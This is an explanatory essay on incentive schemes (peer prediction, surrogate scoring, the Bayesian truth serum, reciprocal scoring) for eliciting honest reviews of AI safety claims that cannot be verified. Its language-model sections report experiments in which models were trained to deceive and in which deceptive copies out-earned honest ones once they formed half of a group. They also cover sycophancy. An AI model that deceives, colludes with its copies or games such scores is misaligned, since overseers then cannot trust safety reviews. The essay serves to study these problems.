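Some claims, such as that a model lied deliberately, may never have an outcome to score them against. A *verification-free method* scores such claims against other people's answers instead. The *reference answer* is the answer the scorer compares a report with.

Suppose the three authors' safety verdict is that developers can safely rely on their probe to catch a model's deliberate lies. A funder hires two reviewers, Ruth and Omar, who study the evidence separately and each answer "safe" or "unsafe".

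### Paying for agreement

Paying each reviewer $100 when their answers match lets Ruth and Omar collect the money every time by always saying "safe", without reading anything. Always saying "unsafe" would pay just as well, but "safe" is the easier habit to fall into if most verdicts are favourable and the developer prefers that answer.

The scheme fails even if the reviewers never coordinate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of verdicts like this one are true. A careful reviewer comes away with the impression "safe" 90% of the time when the verdict is true and 40% of the time when it is false, because some flaws are hard to spot. Now Ruth finds what looks like a serious flaw. By Bayes' rule, her probability that the verdict is true falls from 0.8 to 0.4. But she still expects Omar to say "safe" with probability

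0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.60

A reviewer paid for agreeing with others might earn $60 on average by hiding a flaw and $40 by reporting it. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives the example of an eBay seller with an excellent record. A buyer who has a bad experience still expects the next buyer to have a good one, so a buyer paid for agreement doesn't report it.

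### Scoring the forecast that an answer implies

Miller and colleagues solve this problem by treating each answer as evidence about the next one. The scorer starts from a prior, which here consists of the 80% share of verdicts that are true and the two rates at which reviewers form the impression "safe". Ruth only has to give her answer. The scorer uses Bayes' rule to turn it into a forecast of Omar's answer, then scores that forecast with a proper scoring rule once Omar has answered.

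The forecast probability that Omar will say "safe" is 0.85 if Ruth says "safe" and 0.60 if she says "unsafe". Her Brier losses are as follows.

| Ruth's answer | Forecast that Omar says "safe" | Loss if Omar says "safe" | Loss if Omar says "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe" | 0.85 | 0.0225 | 0.7225 |
| "Unsafe" | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 |

If Ruth has found a flaw, she expects a loss of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24 from reporting it and 0.30 from hiding it. If she has found none, she expects 0.13 from saying "safe" and 0.19 from inventing a flaw. Honesty has the lower expected loss in both cases because a proper rule minimizes her expected loss when the forecast matches her belief, and only her honest answer leads the scorer to that forecast. The scorer can score Omar the same way, using Ruth's answer as the reference.

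The gain from honesty is often small. In an example from Miller and colleagues, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and a user has an 85% chance of liking it if it is good and a 45% chance if it is bad. A user who dislikes the product expects a logarithmic score of −0.69 for saying so and −0.75 for claiming to like it (higher is better).

Miller and colleagues note that honest reporting remains the best strategy when every payment is multiplied by the same number, so a scorer can raise payments enough to outweigh a conflict of interest or cover the effort of a proper review. For safety reviews, the multiplier may have to be very large. A reviewer who says "safe" without reading anything has an expected loss of 0.1625, while one who studies the evidence and answers honestly has an expected loss of 0.15. If studying the evidence takes $500 worth of the reviewer's time, the 0.0125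 reduction in expected loss covers it only if each unit of loss is worth at least $40,000. At that rate, the payment to a reviewer who said "safe" would vary by $28,000 depending on the other reviewer's answer. Averaging the losses over several reference reviewers would reduce this risk but not eliminate it, because the reviewer doesn't know whether the verdict is true.

### What the reviewers must believe

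This method depends on three assumptions. First, the reviewers' evidence must be informative, meaning that what Ruth saw changes what she expects Omar to say. Otherwise, the two forecasts in the table would be equal and her answer wouldn't affect her loss. Second, the reviewers and the scorer must share a prior. Third, the reviewers must not collude.

The shared prior is a strong assumption in a field where people disagree about how much to trust each other's results. Suppose Ruth privately thinks that 95% of such verdicts are true, while the scorer uses 80%. After finding a flaw, she still gives the verdict a probability of 0.76 and expects Omar to say "safe" with probability 0.78. The scorer treats her report as one of two forecasts of Omar's answer: 0.85 if she says "safe" and 0.60 if she doesn't. Since 0.85 is closer to her belief, she expects a better score from saying "safe". The method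 would therefore discourage the reviewers who trust the field most from reporting flaws they find.

Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the prior from past ratings, and asking reviewers for their own prior beliefs before they see the product. A website with thousands of ratings can easily estimate the prior from them, but alignment has no comparable archive of safety verdicts. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) cites a proof by Jurca and Faltings that no method can guarantee honesty if the scorer doesn't know the prior and each person gives only an answer. The scorer can avoid this problem by asking each reviewer for a second piece of information, as the Bayesian truth serum does, or by inferring the missing information from answers to many questions.

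Collusion is a more serious problem. If Ruth and Omar both always say "safe", each has a loss of 0.0225, compared with an average of 0.15 if both are honest. This is an equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing their answer alone. If Ruth said "unsafe" while Omar kept saying "safe", her loss would rise to 0.16. Honest reviewing is also an equilibrium, but its average loss is higher. Liu and Chen cite an experiment in which people settled on dishonest equilibria more often than on the honest one.

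### Comparing answers across many claims

A reviewer who always says "safe" agrees with other reviewers as often when they are judging different claims as when they are judging the same one. Scorers can use this to penalise uninformative agreement. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2023) traces the approach to two papers from around 2013, one by Dasgupta and Ghosh and one by Witkowski and Parkes.

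In its simplest form, the scorer gives Ruth a point if she and Omar agree on a claim they both reviewed, and subtracts a point if her answer on a second claim matches his answer on a third. If both are honest, and all the claims resemble the running example, they agree on the same claim 76% of the time. Their answers on different claims match 68% of the time, because both say "safe" so often. Each therefore earns 0.08 points per claim on average. If both always say "safe", their answers match 100% of the time in both comparisons, so they earn nothing.

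The subtraction also removes Ruth's reason to hide a flaw. After finding one, she expects Omar to say "unsafe" about this claim with probability 0.4, but he says it about only 20% of other claims, so answering "unsafe" earns her an expected 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 points. Answering "safe" earns her an expected 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. The scorer needs no prior, because they can estimate how often Omar gives each answer from the other claims. According to Liu and colleagues, Dasgupta and Ghosh showed that for yes-or-no answers the honest equilibrium has the highest expected score.

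That result covers reviewers who base their answers on their own private evidence, but not those who rely on something irrelevant that they can all see. Suppose half of the claims come from famous laboratories and every reviewer says "safe" to those and "unsafe" to the rest. They then agree on every shared claim and on only half of the mismatched ones, which earns 0.5 points per claim, over six times what honest answers earn. They could do this without planning it if each trusted the laboratory's name. Liu and colleagues accept that when people share such side information, no method can guarantee truthful answers without access to the truth.

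### Treating a reviewer as a noisy outcome

The methods so far reward a reviewer for being informative about other reviewers' answers, but the funder would rather know how accurate a report is. Surrogate scoring, which SCORE used for its survey prizes, is meant to estimate the loss that a report would have received if the truth were known.

Return to the three authors, who report a probability q that their verdict is true. The scorer has Omar's answer and knows how often reviewers like Omar are wrong:

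- e₁ is the chance that the reviewer says "unsafe" when the verdict is true, here 0.1.
- e₀ is the chance that the reviewer says "safe" when the verdict is false, here 0.4.

If the scorer treated Omar's answer as the outcome, the authors would do best by forecasting Omar. Authors who believe the verdict with probability 0.7 would report 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75. To prevent this, the scorer looks for a charge A when Omar says "safe" and a charge B when he says "unsafe" that average out to the right loss whether the verdict is true or false. Writing S for the ordinary loss, the two conditions are

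(1 − e₁)A + e₁B = S(q, true)

e₀A + (1 − e₀)B = S(q, false)

The solution is

A = [(1 − e₀) × S(q, true) − e₁ × S(q, false)] / (1 − e₁ − e₀)

B = [(1 − e₁) × S(q, false) − e₀ × S(q, true)] / (1 − e₁ − e₀)

Setting e₁ to 0 and e₀ to 1 − d gives the corrected charge for claims that can be refuted but never confirmed.

With a report of 0.7, the ordinary Brier losses are 0.09 and 0.49. The formulas give

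A = (0.6 × 0.09 − 0.1 × 0.49) / 0.5 = 0.01

B = (0.9 × 0.49 − 0.4 × 0.09) / 0.5 = 0.81

If the verdict is true, the expected charge is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. If it is false, the expected charge is 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.81 = 0.49. Both equal the ordinary loss, so the authors again do best by reporting what they believe.

The correction assumes that, given the truth, Omar's mistakes are independent of the authors' evidence. It also makes each charge less reliable. Liu and colleagues show that the charge's variance grows with the inverse square of 1 − e₁ − e₀, a difference that is close to zero when the reviewer's answer hardly depends on the truth. The table gives the charges for authors who believe 0.7 and report 0.7.

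| e₁ | e₀ | Charge if "safe" | Charge if "unsafe" | Variance, compared with knowing the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 3.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.51 | 1.49 | 27 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.31 | 3.69 | 54 |

A reviewer who misses 80% of false verdicts is of little use even if that reviewer rarely raises a false alarm.

### Estimating error rates without knowing the truth

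Nobody can look up how often reviewers approve false safety verdicts. Liu and colleagues estimate the error rates from how often reviewers agree. The scorer gives each claim to at least three reviewers and records three frequencies: how often one reviewer says "safe" (α), how often two both do (β), and how often three all do (γ). If p is the share of verdicts that are true, then

α = p(1 − e₁) + (1 − p)e₀

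β = p(1 − e₁)² + (1 − p)e₀²

γ = p(1 − e₁)³ + (1 − p)e₀³

In the running example, the scorer would see frequencies of 0.80, 0.68 and 0.596. To solve for the error rates, the scorer computes

a = (γ − αβ) / (β − α²) = 0.052 / 0.04 = 1.3

b = (αγ − β²) / (β − α²) = 0.0144 / 0.04 = 0.36

These are the sum and the product of 1 − e₁ and e₀. The two numbers with sum 1.3 and product 0.36 are 0.9 and 0.4, so this recovers the true error rates.

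But the same frequencies fit two possibilities equally well. In one, 80% of verdicts are true and reviewers are mostly right. In the other, 20% are true, and reviewers approve 90% of the false ones and 40% of the true ones. To choose between them, the scorer has to know whether more than half of the verdicts are true. Liu and colleagues consider this easy to find out in practice, and for replication studies it may be. For safety verdicts, it is roughly what the funder wanted the reviewers to find out. Testing a random sample of related claims could answer this if the share of true verdicts isn't too close to half.

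The estimates also need a lot of data. Both formulas divide by β − α², which is only 0.04 in the example. With 100 claims and three reviewers on each, chance alone would typically shift that difference by about 0.014, a third of its size. Because the method pools claims, it assumes that reviewers have the same error rates on all of them. A batch that mixes routine benchmark results with judgements about a model's motives would break that assumption.

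If these conditions hold and the scorer has enough claims and reviewers, honest reporting is each reviewer's best strategy whatever the others do, as long as each person follows the same strategy on every claim and the others' answers carry some information. This is a stronger guarantee than an equilibrium, because nobody has to trust anyone else to be honest. Liu and Chen show that if everyone always gives the same answer, the estimated error rates add up to exactly 1, so the scorer can tell that the answers are uninformative and give everyone a score of zero. Higher scores are better in their system, but a loss of zero would be a perfect result. A scorer who uses losses should therefore pay each person a fee minus the loss, and withhold the whole fee when the answers are uninformative.

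Liu and colleagues tested the method on 14 sets of human forecasts and answers to questions whose outcomes were known. They computed surrogate losses from the answers alone and compared them with the real losses. In nine of the 14 sets, the correlation between people's surrogate and real losses was above 0.8 under all three scoring rules they tried. The surrogate losses were about 20% too low on average. When the researchers kept only four or five answers per question, the correlations fell but still exceeded 0.5 in at least half of the sets.

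Picking out the best individuals was harder. Of the people whom the surrogate Brier loss put in the top 10%, 40% belonged there. In the seven sets from geopolitical forecasting projects, the majority was right on 86% to 96% of questions. The team applied the method to old data, so the test shows how well it measures accuracy, but not whether people paid according to their scores would answer honestly.

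### When reviewers make the same mistakes

The equations for β and γ multiply the reviewers' error rates together, which is correct only if their errors are independent given the truth. Suppose instead that 40% of false verdicts contain a persuasive mistake that fools every reviewer, and the rest fool none. Each reviewer still misses 40% of false verdicts, but they all miss the same ones, so β rises to 0.728 and γ to 0.663.

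From these frequencies, the scorer would conclude that reviewers approve only 0.7% of false verdicts, when the real figure is 40%. The scorer would also estimate that 88% of verdicts are true, instead of 80%. It would mistake shared errors for skill because it can see only that the reviewers agree. An author who thinks a verdict has a 0.7 probability of being true would then do best by reporting 0.82.

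Correct error rates don't help if the authors know what will fool the reviewer. Suppose the authors are 70% confident in their verdict but are sure that Omar will say "safe", because their paper contains a chart that everyone finds convincing. They will receive charge A whatever the truth is. Charge A is lowest at a report of 1, where it is a reward of 0.2, so they would do best by claiming certainty.

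Alignment reviewers are likely to share mistakes, since they read the same papers and use the same benchmarks. Litvak's eleven AI systems tended to miss the same planted errors, so AI reviewers may share even more mistakes. A scorer can plant errors to estimate how much reviewers' mistakes overlap, but nobody will think to plant a mistaken belief that the whole field holds.

### An experiment with language models

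*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, January 2026) applies peer prediction to language models, with the aim of evaluating and training models that are too capable for any available judge to grade. In this method, a small language model, called the expert, uses one answer to forecast another, so nobody has to write down a prior.

Take two large models that answer the same question. The expert first estimates the probability of the second model's exact answer without seeing the first model's answer, and then again after seeing it. The first model's payment is

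ln Pr(second answer, given the first) − ln Pr(second answer)

If reading the first answer raises the probability from 20% to 40%, the reward is 0.69. If a misleading answer lowers it from 20% to 10%, the reward is −0.69. The expert also sees three earlier questions with both models' answers, so it can learn how each model tends to answer. If both models always gave the same stock reply, an expert that had learned this could predict the second reply just as well without the first, and the reward would be zero. The subtraction therefore removes the reward for empty agreement, as the comparison across claims does.

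Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models share a prior, honesty is an equilibrium under this score, and no other equilibrium gives any model a higher expected score. They also prove an approximate version for models with different priors, provided the group of models and experts is large and varied.

Their 37,079 questions came from 85 domains, including mathematics, medicine, law and philosophy. Most were exam questions with known answers, which the researchers used only to measure accuracy. For the training experiment, they first trained Llama 3.1 8B to deceive, using 50,000 false but convincing answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher peer prediction score. This second round of training recovered most of the accuracy lost in the first, although the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters and the model being trained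 had 8 billion. Training on grades from a judge did worse, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

In a second set of experiments, the researchers tested how well each method distinguished honest from deceptive copies of the same model. Judges that graded answers directly did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the models were over 100 times larger than the expert, and it tended to work better as the size gap widened. Qiu and colleagues suggest that an expert too weak to solve a question has to rely on the answer it is given, so an honest answer helps it more and a deceptive one hurts it more.

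The advantage varies widely with the choice of models. With an expert of 0.36 billion parameters and answers from a 3-billion-parameter model, the honest copy out-earned the deceptive one on 80% of questions. With a 3-billion-parameter expert and a 7-billion-parameter model, it did so on only 44%, which is below chance. Payments were also weakly related to whether an individual answer was correct. The correlation was 0.19 with an expert of 0.5 billion parameters but −0.16 with one of 7 billion, while grades from a 7-billion-parameter judge reached 0.24. Qiu and colleagues note that comparing a continuous payment with a right-or-wrong label always produces low correlations, but this doesn't explain why one was negative.

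The correlation between average payment and average accuracy across groups of questions also varied by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Judging whether evidence from a proxy carries over to a dangerous model may be more like answering humanities questions than mathematics questions.

The theorems cover only the case where one model deceives and the rest are honest, and they don't cover collusion. In one experiment with four copies of Llama 3.1 8B and a 7-billion-parameter expert, the honest copies earned more when one copy was deceptive, but the deceptive copies earned more when at least half were deceptive. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, the honest copies still earned more when two of the four were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were. The overall pattern was the same with participants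 from different model families, and with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human approval.

### From exam questions to research claims

Well-informed models can find the answer to an exam question, and those that do will tend to agree. Reviewers of a safety verdict, however, may agree because they all missed the same flaw. Before anyone relies on these payments for research claims, a study would have to show that the payments favour correct reviewers when most reviewers are wrong.

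Qiu and colleagues argue that someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, so the better-informed answer helps to predict the worse-informed one, but not the reverse. This requires a full answer, so a scorer should ask reviewers for a written argument. The answers in their experiments were typically 300 to 1,000 words long and included the reasoning, whereas a reviewer who writes only "unsafe" tells the expert very little about why others would say "safe".

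Researchers could run such a study on claims that resolve quickly, such as those in the Anthropic fellows' study, which produced many methods for fixing known failures and tested the leading ones on a hidden benchmark. A team could ask several AI reviewers to argue in writing whether each method will pass, then compute the payments before looking at the hidden results. The test depends on cases where most reviewers were wrong. If these made up 15% of verdicts, 200 claims would provide about 30, enough to detect a strong effect but not a modest one. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing the expert on tasks with known answers. For safety verdicts, those tasks would have to come from claims that have already resolved, which may be easier than the ones that never will.

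The study would also have to test reviewers that are copies of one model, since a developer that automates its own safety research may well use them. If one copy is deceptive, the others probably are too, and in the experiment with the 7-billion-parameter expert, the rewards favoured deception once half of the group was deceptive.

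## Bayesian truth serum: rewarding answers more common than predicted

The original form of peer prediction needs a scorer who knows the reviewers' prior. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, removed that requirement by also asking each person to predict how everyone else will answer. The scorer then gives the highest scores to answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted.

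Suppose a funder asks several hundred reviewers whether the three authors' safety verdict is sound. Each reviewer answers "sound" or "unsound" and predicts what share of reviewers will give each answer.

### The payment

Let a be the share of reviewers who gave an answer, g the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share (the nth root of n predictions multiplied together), and r the reviewer's own prediction. A reviewer who gives answer k receives

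ln(aₖ / gₖ) + α × Σ aⱼ ln(rⱼ / aⱼ)

The sum runs over all possible answers, and α is a positive weight that the scorer chooses. The score is a payment, so higher is better.

The first term is the information score. If 30% of reviewers say "unsound" when the group predicted 15%, that answer scores ln(0.30/0.15) = 0.69. "Sound", at 70% against a predicted 85%, scores ln(0.70/0.85) = −0.19.

The second term, the prediction score, is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other. A reviewer who predicted 15% gets 0.3 × ln(0.15/0.30) + 0.7 × ln(0.85/0.70) = −0.07. With α set to 1, this reviewer earns a total of 0.62 for saying "unsound" and loses 0.27 for saying "sound". Anyone who predicts 0% for an answer that somebody gives would lose an infinite amount, so the scorer should limit predictions to a range such as 1% to 99%.

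### Why a minority view can be worth stating

A reviewer who expects to be outvoted can still expect to be paid, because the payment depends on how common an answer is compared with the average prediction, not on whether most reviewers give it. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) illustrates this with tax returns. People who exaggerate their deductions tend to think the practice is more common than honest taxpayers do, so they expect the average prediction of how common it is to be too low.

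The same reasoning applies to Ruth and Omar, the two reviewers from the peer prediction example. Suppose that 80% of verdicts like this one are sound, and that each reviewer has a 10% chance of finding fault with a sound verdict and a 30% chance of finding fault with an unsound one. Ruth finds a flaw, so by Bayes' rule she expects 19% of reviewers to say "unsound", whereas a reviewer who finds nothing expects 13%. The group's prediction will fall between the two, below Ruth's estimate, so she expects "unsound" to be more common than predicted. Omar finds nothing. He expects 87% to say "sound" and knows that reviewers like Ruth expect only 81%, so he expects "sound" to be more common than predicted.

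In a large group of honest reviewers, the expected information scores are as follows.

| | Says "unsound" | Says "sound" |
|---|---|---|
| Found a flaw | 0.13 | −0.06 |
| Found no flaw | −0.15 | 0.004 |

Both do best by being honest. If the verdict really is unsound, 30% of reviewers will say so and the geometric mean of their predictions will be about 15%, as in the example above.

### Honesty is an equilibrium, but not the only one

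Ruth's reasoning assumes that the other reviewers are honest. If they are, she does best by being honest too, so honesty is an equilibrium. But if everyone said the opposite of what they thought and predicted accordingly, they would each earn the same as if they were all honest. If everyone said "sound" and predicted that everyone would, each payment would be zero.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026), which uses the method to train language models, proves that no answering rule a large group adopts together can earn a higher average information score than honesty. This offers limited protection, because when α is 1 the payments add up to zero across the group, whatever its members say. A group that does the work and answers honestly then earns no more on average than a group whose members all say "sound" without reading anything.

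Lowering α gives honest reviewers a positive average score. In the example, the average information score is 0.021 and the average prediction score is −0.021, so setting α to 0.5 gives honest reviewers about 0.011 each. If reading the evidence takes $500 worth of a reviewer's time, each point would have to pay about $47,000 before the group preferred the honest outcome.

### What the reviewers must believe

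Prelec's result requires three assumptions. The group must be large enough that no single answer noticeably changes the shares. The reviewers must have a common prior, but the scorer no longer needs to know it. And their answers must be *impersonally informative*, which means two reviewers who reach the same conclusion also draw the same inference about how others will answer.

Weaver and Prelec themselves doubt that real surveys meet these conditions. They point out that people with the same opinion make quite different predictions, and that the beliefs people are assumed to hold before forming any opinion are probably mostly theoretical.

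The last assumption causes particular trouble in safety research. Suppose Ruth found the flaw in a piece of code that only she thought to inspect. She might expect only 5% of reviewers to object and the group to predict 15%. She would then expect to earn ln(0.05/0.15) = −1.10 for reporting the flaw and 0.11 for hiding it. A funder would most want to hear from someone who noticed what nobody else could see, but that person may lose money by speaking up, because the method rewards opinions that are a good sign of what others think.

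### Panels of three or more

Only a handful of people may be able to judge a given alignment claim, and with so few, the original method can reward lying more than honesty. Witkowski and Parkes give an example with three people. An item is good with probability 0.7, and people get a good impression of 80% of good items and 10% of bad ones. In a very large group, someone with a good impression expects to score 0.19 by saying so and −0.24 by lying. In a group of three, that person expects to score −0.45 by being honest and 0.30 by lying. How many people the method needs depends on their prior, which the scorer doesn't know.

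Witkowski and Parkes's robust version works with any group of at least three, as long as there are only two possible answers. To score Ruth, the scorer takes Omar's prediction y of the share who will say "unsound" and moves it in the direction of Ruth's answer:

- Ruth says "unsound": f = y + δ
- Ruth says "sound": f = y − δ

Here δ is y or 1 − y, whichever is smaller. The scorer then treats f as a forecast of what a third reviewer, Lena, will say. Writing z = 1 if Lena says "unsound" and 0 if she says "sound", and r for Ruth's own prediction, Ruth's loss is

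(f − z)² + (r − z)²

Witkowski and Parkes state the same rule as a payment. The first term rewards an honest answer, because Ruth expects a smaller squared loss from whichever forecast is closer to what she believes. The second term rewards an honest prediction in the usual way.

Suppose Omar found no flaw and predicts 13%. Ruth doubles this to about 26% if she reports a flaw and cuts it to zero if she reports none. If she did find a flaw, she puts the chance that Lena objects at 17%, which is closer to 26%. If she found none, she puts it at just under 13%, which is slightly closer to zero. Averaged over Omar's possible predictions, her expected loss on the first term is 0.16 if she reports a flaw she found and 0.19 if she hides it. If she found nothing, her expected loss is 0.133 for saying so and 0.137 for inventing a flaw, and a difference of 0.004 would not deter anyone with a grudge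 against the authors.

The robust version still assumes a common prior, and it makes collusion more attractive. If all three say "sound" and predict that nobody will say "unsound", they each get the best possible loss, zero. Witkowski and Parkes also describe a method that does not assume a common prior and works with only two people, but it requires a prediction from each person both before and after they see the evidence. A funder could collect both from reviewers who have not yet opened the paper, but in a small field, many of them will already have heard about the result and formed a view.

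### Paying for honesty and picking the right answer

The payments give each reviewer a reason to be honest, but an honest panel can still be wrong. The *surprisingly popular* rule, which Prelec and two colleagues published in 2017, uses the same two questions to pick the answer whose actual share exceeds its predicted share by the most. In the running example, 70% of reviewers say "sound", but the rule picks "unsound" because its 30% share is well above the predicted 15%.

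In that example, the rule gets the right answer where a majority vote fails. Reviewers miss 70% of unsound verdicts, so most say "sound" whether or not the verdict is sound. When a verdict is sound, 10% say "unsound", which is less than the 14% or so that the group predicts, so the rule picks "sound". When it is unsound, 30% say "unsound", which is more than the group predicts, so the rule picks "unsound".

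According to *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025), the original guarantee covers an infinite number of equally competent judges. It doesn't extend to a panel of ten. If the correct verdict is "sound" and each reviewer has a 10% chance of objecting, two or more of the ten will object 26% of the time. The rule then wrongly picks "unsound", because at least 20% of reviewers object when the prediction was 14%. Counting both kinds of mistake, the rule would be wrong about 24% of the time in this example, and a majority vote about 18%.

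The rule can also fail with a large panel if the reviewers' predictions are wrong. Suppose a sound verdict comes from a famous laboratory, and reviewers predict that only 5% will object because they assume everyone else trusts the name. If the usual 10% object, the rule picks "unsound".

Ai and colleagues studied the rule for combining answers from different language models. They estimated each model's expectations from how often models agree across many questions, instead of asking for predictions. They prove that, in their setting, the correct answer's expected lead is at least as large under majority voting as under the rule. They suggest that the rule helps human crowds by correcting a systematic bias that language models have less of. Their proof assumes that the models err independently and that the answer labels are shuffled so that no answer is favoured in advance. Safety reviewers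 may well lean towards "sound", so the proof doesn't show how well the rule would work on safety verdicts. A cautious funder could treat a larger minority than predicted as a reason to investigate the claim further before settling on a verdict.

### Does it change what people say?

In a 2012 survey, three researchers, including the method's inventor, emailed 5,964 psychologists at major US universities and got 2,155 responses. Respondents said anonymously whether they had ever engaged in each of ten questionable research practices. They also estimated how many other psychologists had done so, and how many of those would admit it. The researchers promised to donate to charity on each respondent's behalf. They told one group that the size of the donation would depend on how truthful their answers were, as scored by the truth serum, and linked to Prelec's article without giving details of the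 formula. They told the control group only that there would be a donation.

| Practice | Admitted it, control group | Admitted it, truth serum group |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |
| Stopping data collection early after getting the desired result | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Reporting an unexpected finding as predicted | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Reporting only the studies that "worked" | 45.8% | 50.0% |
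| Leaving out some of a study's measures | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Leaving out some of a study's conditions | 27.7% | 27.4% |

Admissions rose most for the practices that respondents considered least defensible, where people have the most reason to lie. But only two of the ten differences, for stopping early and for claiming to have predicted a finding, were statistically significant after correcting for ten comparisons. The tripling for falsified data is based on very few people. The researchers also assumed that more admissions meant more honesty, and could not separate the effect of the payment from the effect of asking people to tell the truth.

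Weaver and Prelec asked 133 people which of 72 names and terms they recognised. To catch false answers, they included 24 invented items among the 72 without telling participants. Some participants earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to know. Others learned that a scoring system rewarded honesty and that the top third of scorers would win $25. A third group got both incentives, and a control group got neither.

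The control group claimed to recognise 20% of the invented items, and those paid per item claimed 42%. The truth serum groups claimed 14%, whether or not they were also paid per item. Recognition of real items hardly differed between the control and truth serum groups, so the truth serum did not simply make people say "no" more often.

The scores also showed how much the method depends on other people's honesty. When Weaver and Prelec calculated them for the group that was paid only per item, claiming to know an invented item scored 0.23 on average, while denying it scored 0.08, because so many people had exaggerated that such claims were more common than predicted. In a second experiment, 54% of the truth serum group said they recognised the invented grammatical term "interjunction", probably because they sincerely confused it with "interjection", a mistake that paying for honesty does not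 prevent.

### The promise and the formula

In most of these experiments, participants knew only that honest answers would earn them more money. They could not have worked out their scores, and the researchers could have paid them at random without anyone noticing. Lehmann (2024) calls this "the intimidation method" in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*. After reviewing more than 25 mechanisms and the studies that tested them, Lehmann concludes that promising to reward honesty slightly but robustly improves accuracy, while evidence for the mechanisms themselves is "sparse and generally weak". Lehmann does not yet recommend using them in science, policy or business.

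In *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (2017), Frank, Cebrian and colleagues asked people to flip coins and roll dice, and paid them more for reporting heads and high numbers. Telling people that honesty would pay reduced the exaggeration, but showing them their truth serum scores as they went along added little.

The best evidence that the formula itself has an effect comes from another of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, in which 27 people saw what each answer had earned but were given no explanation. They claimed to know fewer invented items as the survey went on, so they seem to have learned from the payments. Overall, they claimed to know 19% of the invented items, compared with 24% for a control group paid a flat 25 cents per item and 13% for people who had heard the explanation. Lehmann counts this as weak evidence, and 27 people is a small sample.

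Two registered reports, for which a journal reviews the plan before data collection, have produced results unfavorable to the method. In *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum* (2022), Schoenegger and Verheyen found no significant difference between people under the truth serum and people with no incentive, and counted this as a failure to replicate an earlier positive result. Their sample was too small to rule out a slight effect. They also found weak evidence that merely asking people to predict others' answers changes their own. If so, researchers who compare the full method with an ordinary survey can mistake the effect of the extra question for honesty.

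In the other report, *Does Truth Pay?* (2025), Neville and Williams randomly assigned 877 people to the truth serum, the truth serum with an interim payment, or an ordinary payment, and asked them about sensitive subjects. They expected the truth serum to make people more willing to agree with socially undesirable statements, but people given the truth serum agreed with such statements less often. The interim payment made no significant difference.

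A funder therefore has little reason to think the formula would make safety reviewers more honest. The promise might help slightly, but reviewers who know the literature would know that it holds only if everyone else is honest.

### Training language models with the payment

A scoring formula can influence a language model that doesn't understand it, because training makes higher-scoring answers more likely. Mytsyk and colleagues used this to reduce sycophancy. They gave a model with 3 billion parameters a true-or-false question along with a user's opinion, and sampled 64 responses. Each response contained an answer and a prediction of how many people would answer "true". The reward was the truth serum score, computed from those 64 responses alone.

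Before training, adding the user's opinion changed the model's answer on 23% of test questions. After training, it did so on 4%, and accuracy with the opinion included rose from 80% to 93%. Training on the correct answers instead of the reward gave similar results. These figures come from one training run and 100 test questions. Three other models of similar size hardly changed on the same test. A fourth improved, but the researchers had to choose by hand which version to keep, because later versions gave the same answer with or without the user's opinion.

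Removing parts of the payment produced results that make it hard to credit the theory for the full payment's effect. Rewarding only the predictions reduced the share of changed answers by 14 percentage points, compared with 19 for the full payment, even though the prediction score doesn't depend on the answer. Mytsyk and colleagues say their analysis cannot explain this. The robust version for small groups, which has the stronger guarantee of honesty, raised the share by 11 points. Mytsyk and colleagues suspect it failed because it doesn't pay extra for rarer answers. Noise may also have contributed, because this version scores each response against only two others, which makes its rewards much noisier.

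Even where the training worked, it pushed the model towards the answer its own knowledge best supported. If that answer had been wrong, the same reward would have preserved the mistake.

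## Reciprocal scoring and markets that settle on a later forecast

The truth serum asks each reviewer for an answer and for a prediction of everyone else's answers. Reciprocal scoring asks only for the prediction. Karger and colleagues designed it for questions that nobody can settle, such as how many lives a policy would have saved if a government had adopted it. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong track records, splits them into two panels that have no contact, and asks each forecaster to predict the other panel's median forecast. A forecaster who reports f when the other panel's median is m receives a loss of

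(f − m)²

Suppose a funder asks two panels how likely it is that the three authors' safety verdict is sound. If Omar, on one panel, reports 0.7 and the other panel's median is 0.8, his loss is the squared difference, 0.01. He does best by reporting the median he expects, and his score is calculated without using whether the verdict is actually sound. The hope is that the best way to predict a panel of careful people is to study the evidence carefully.

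### One careful forecaster among lazy ones

Karger and colleagues illustrate the risk of laziness with a question about how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Anna, Bob and Charlie can each answer 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each wins a large prize if all three answers match, and nothing otherwise. If two of them say 0, the third can win only by saying 0 too. The same is true of the other two numbers, so there are three equilibria. The organiser can't tell which one the group has settled on without already knowing the careful answer.

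The paper rules out the two lazy equilibria with four assumptions. Anna always does the work. Bob and Charlie know that someone does the work, but not necessarily who. The prize is large enough to justify the effort. Everyone who does the work expects the others who do it to reach the same number. Bob therefore knows that one of the answers he has to match will be the careful one, so neither 0 nor 100 million can win the prize.

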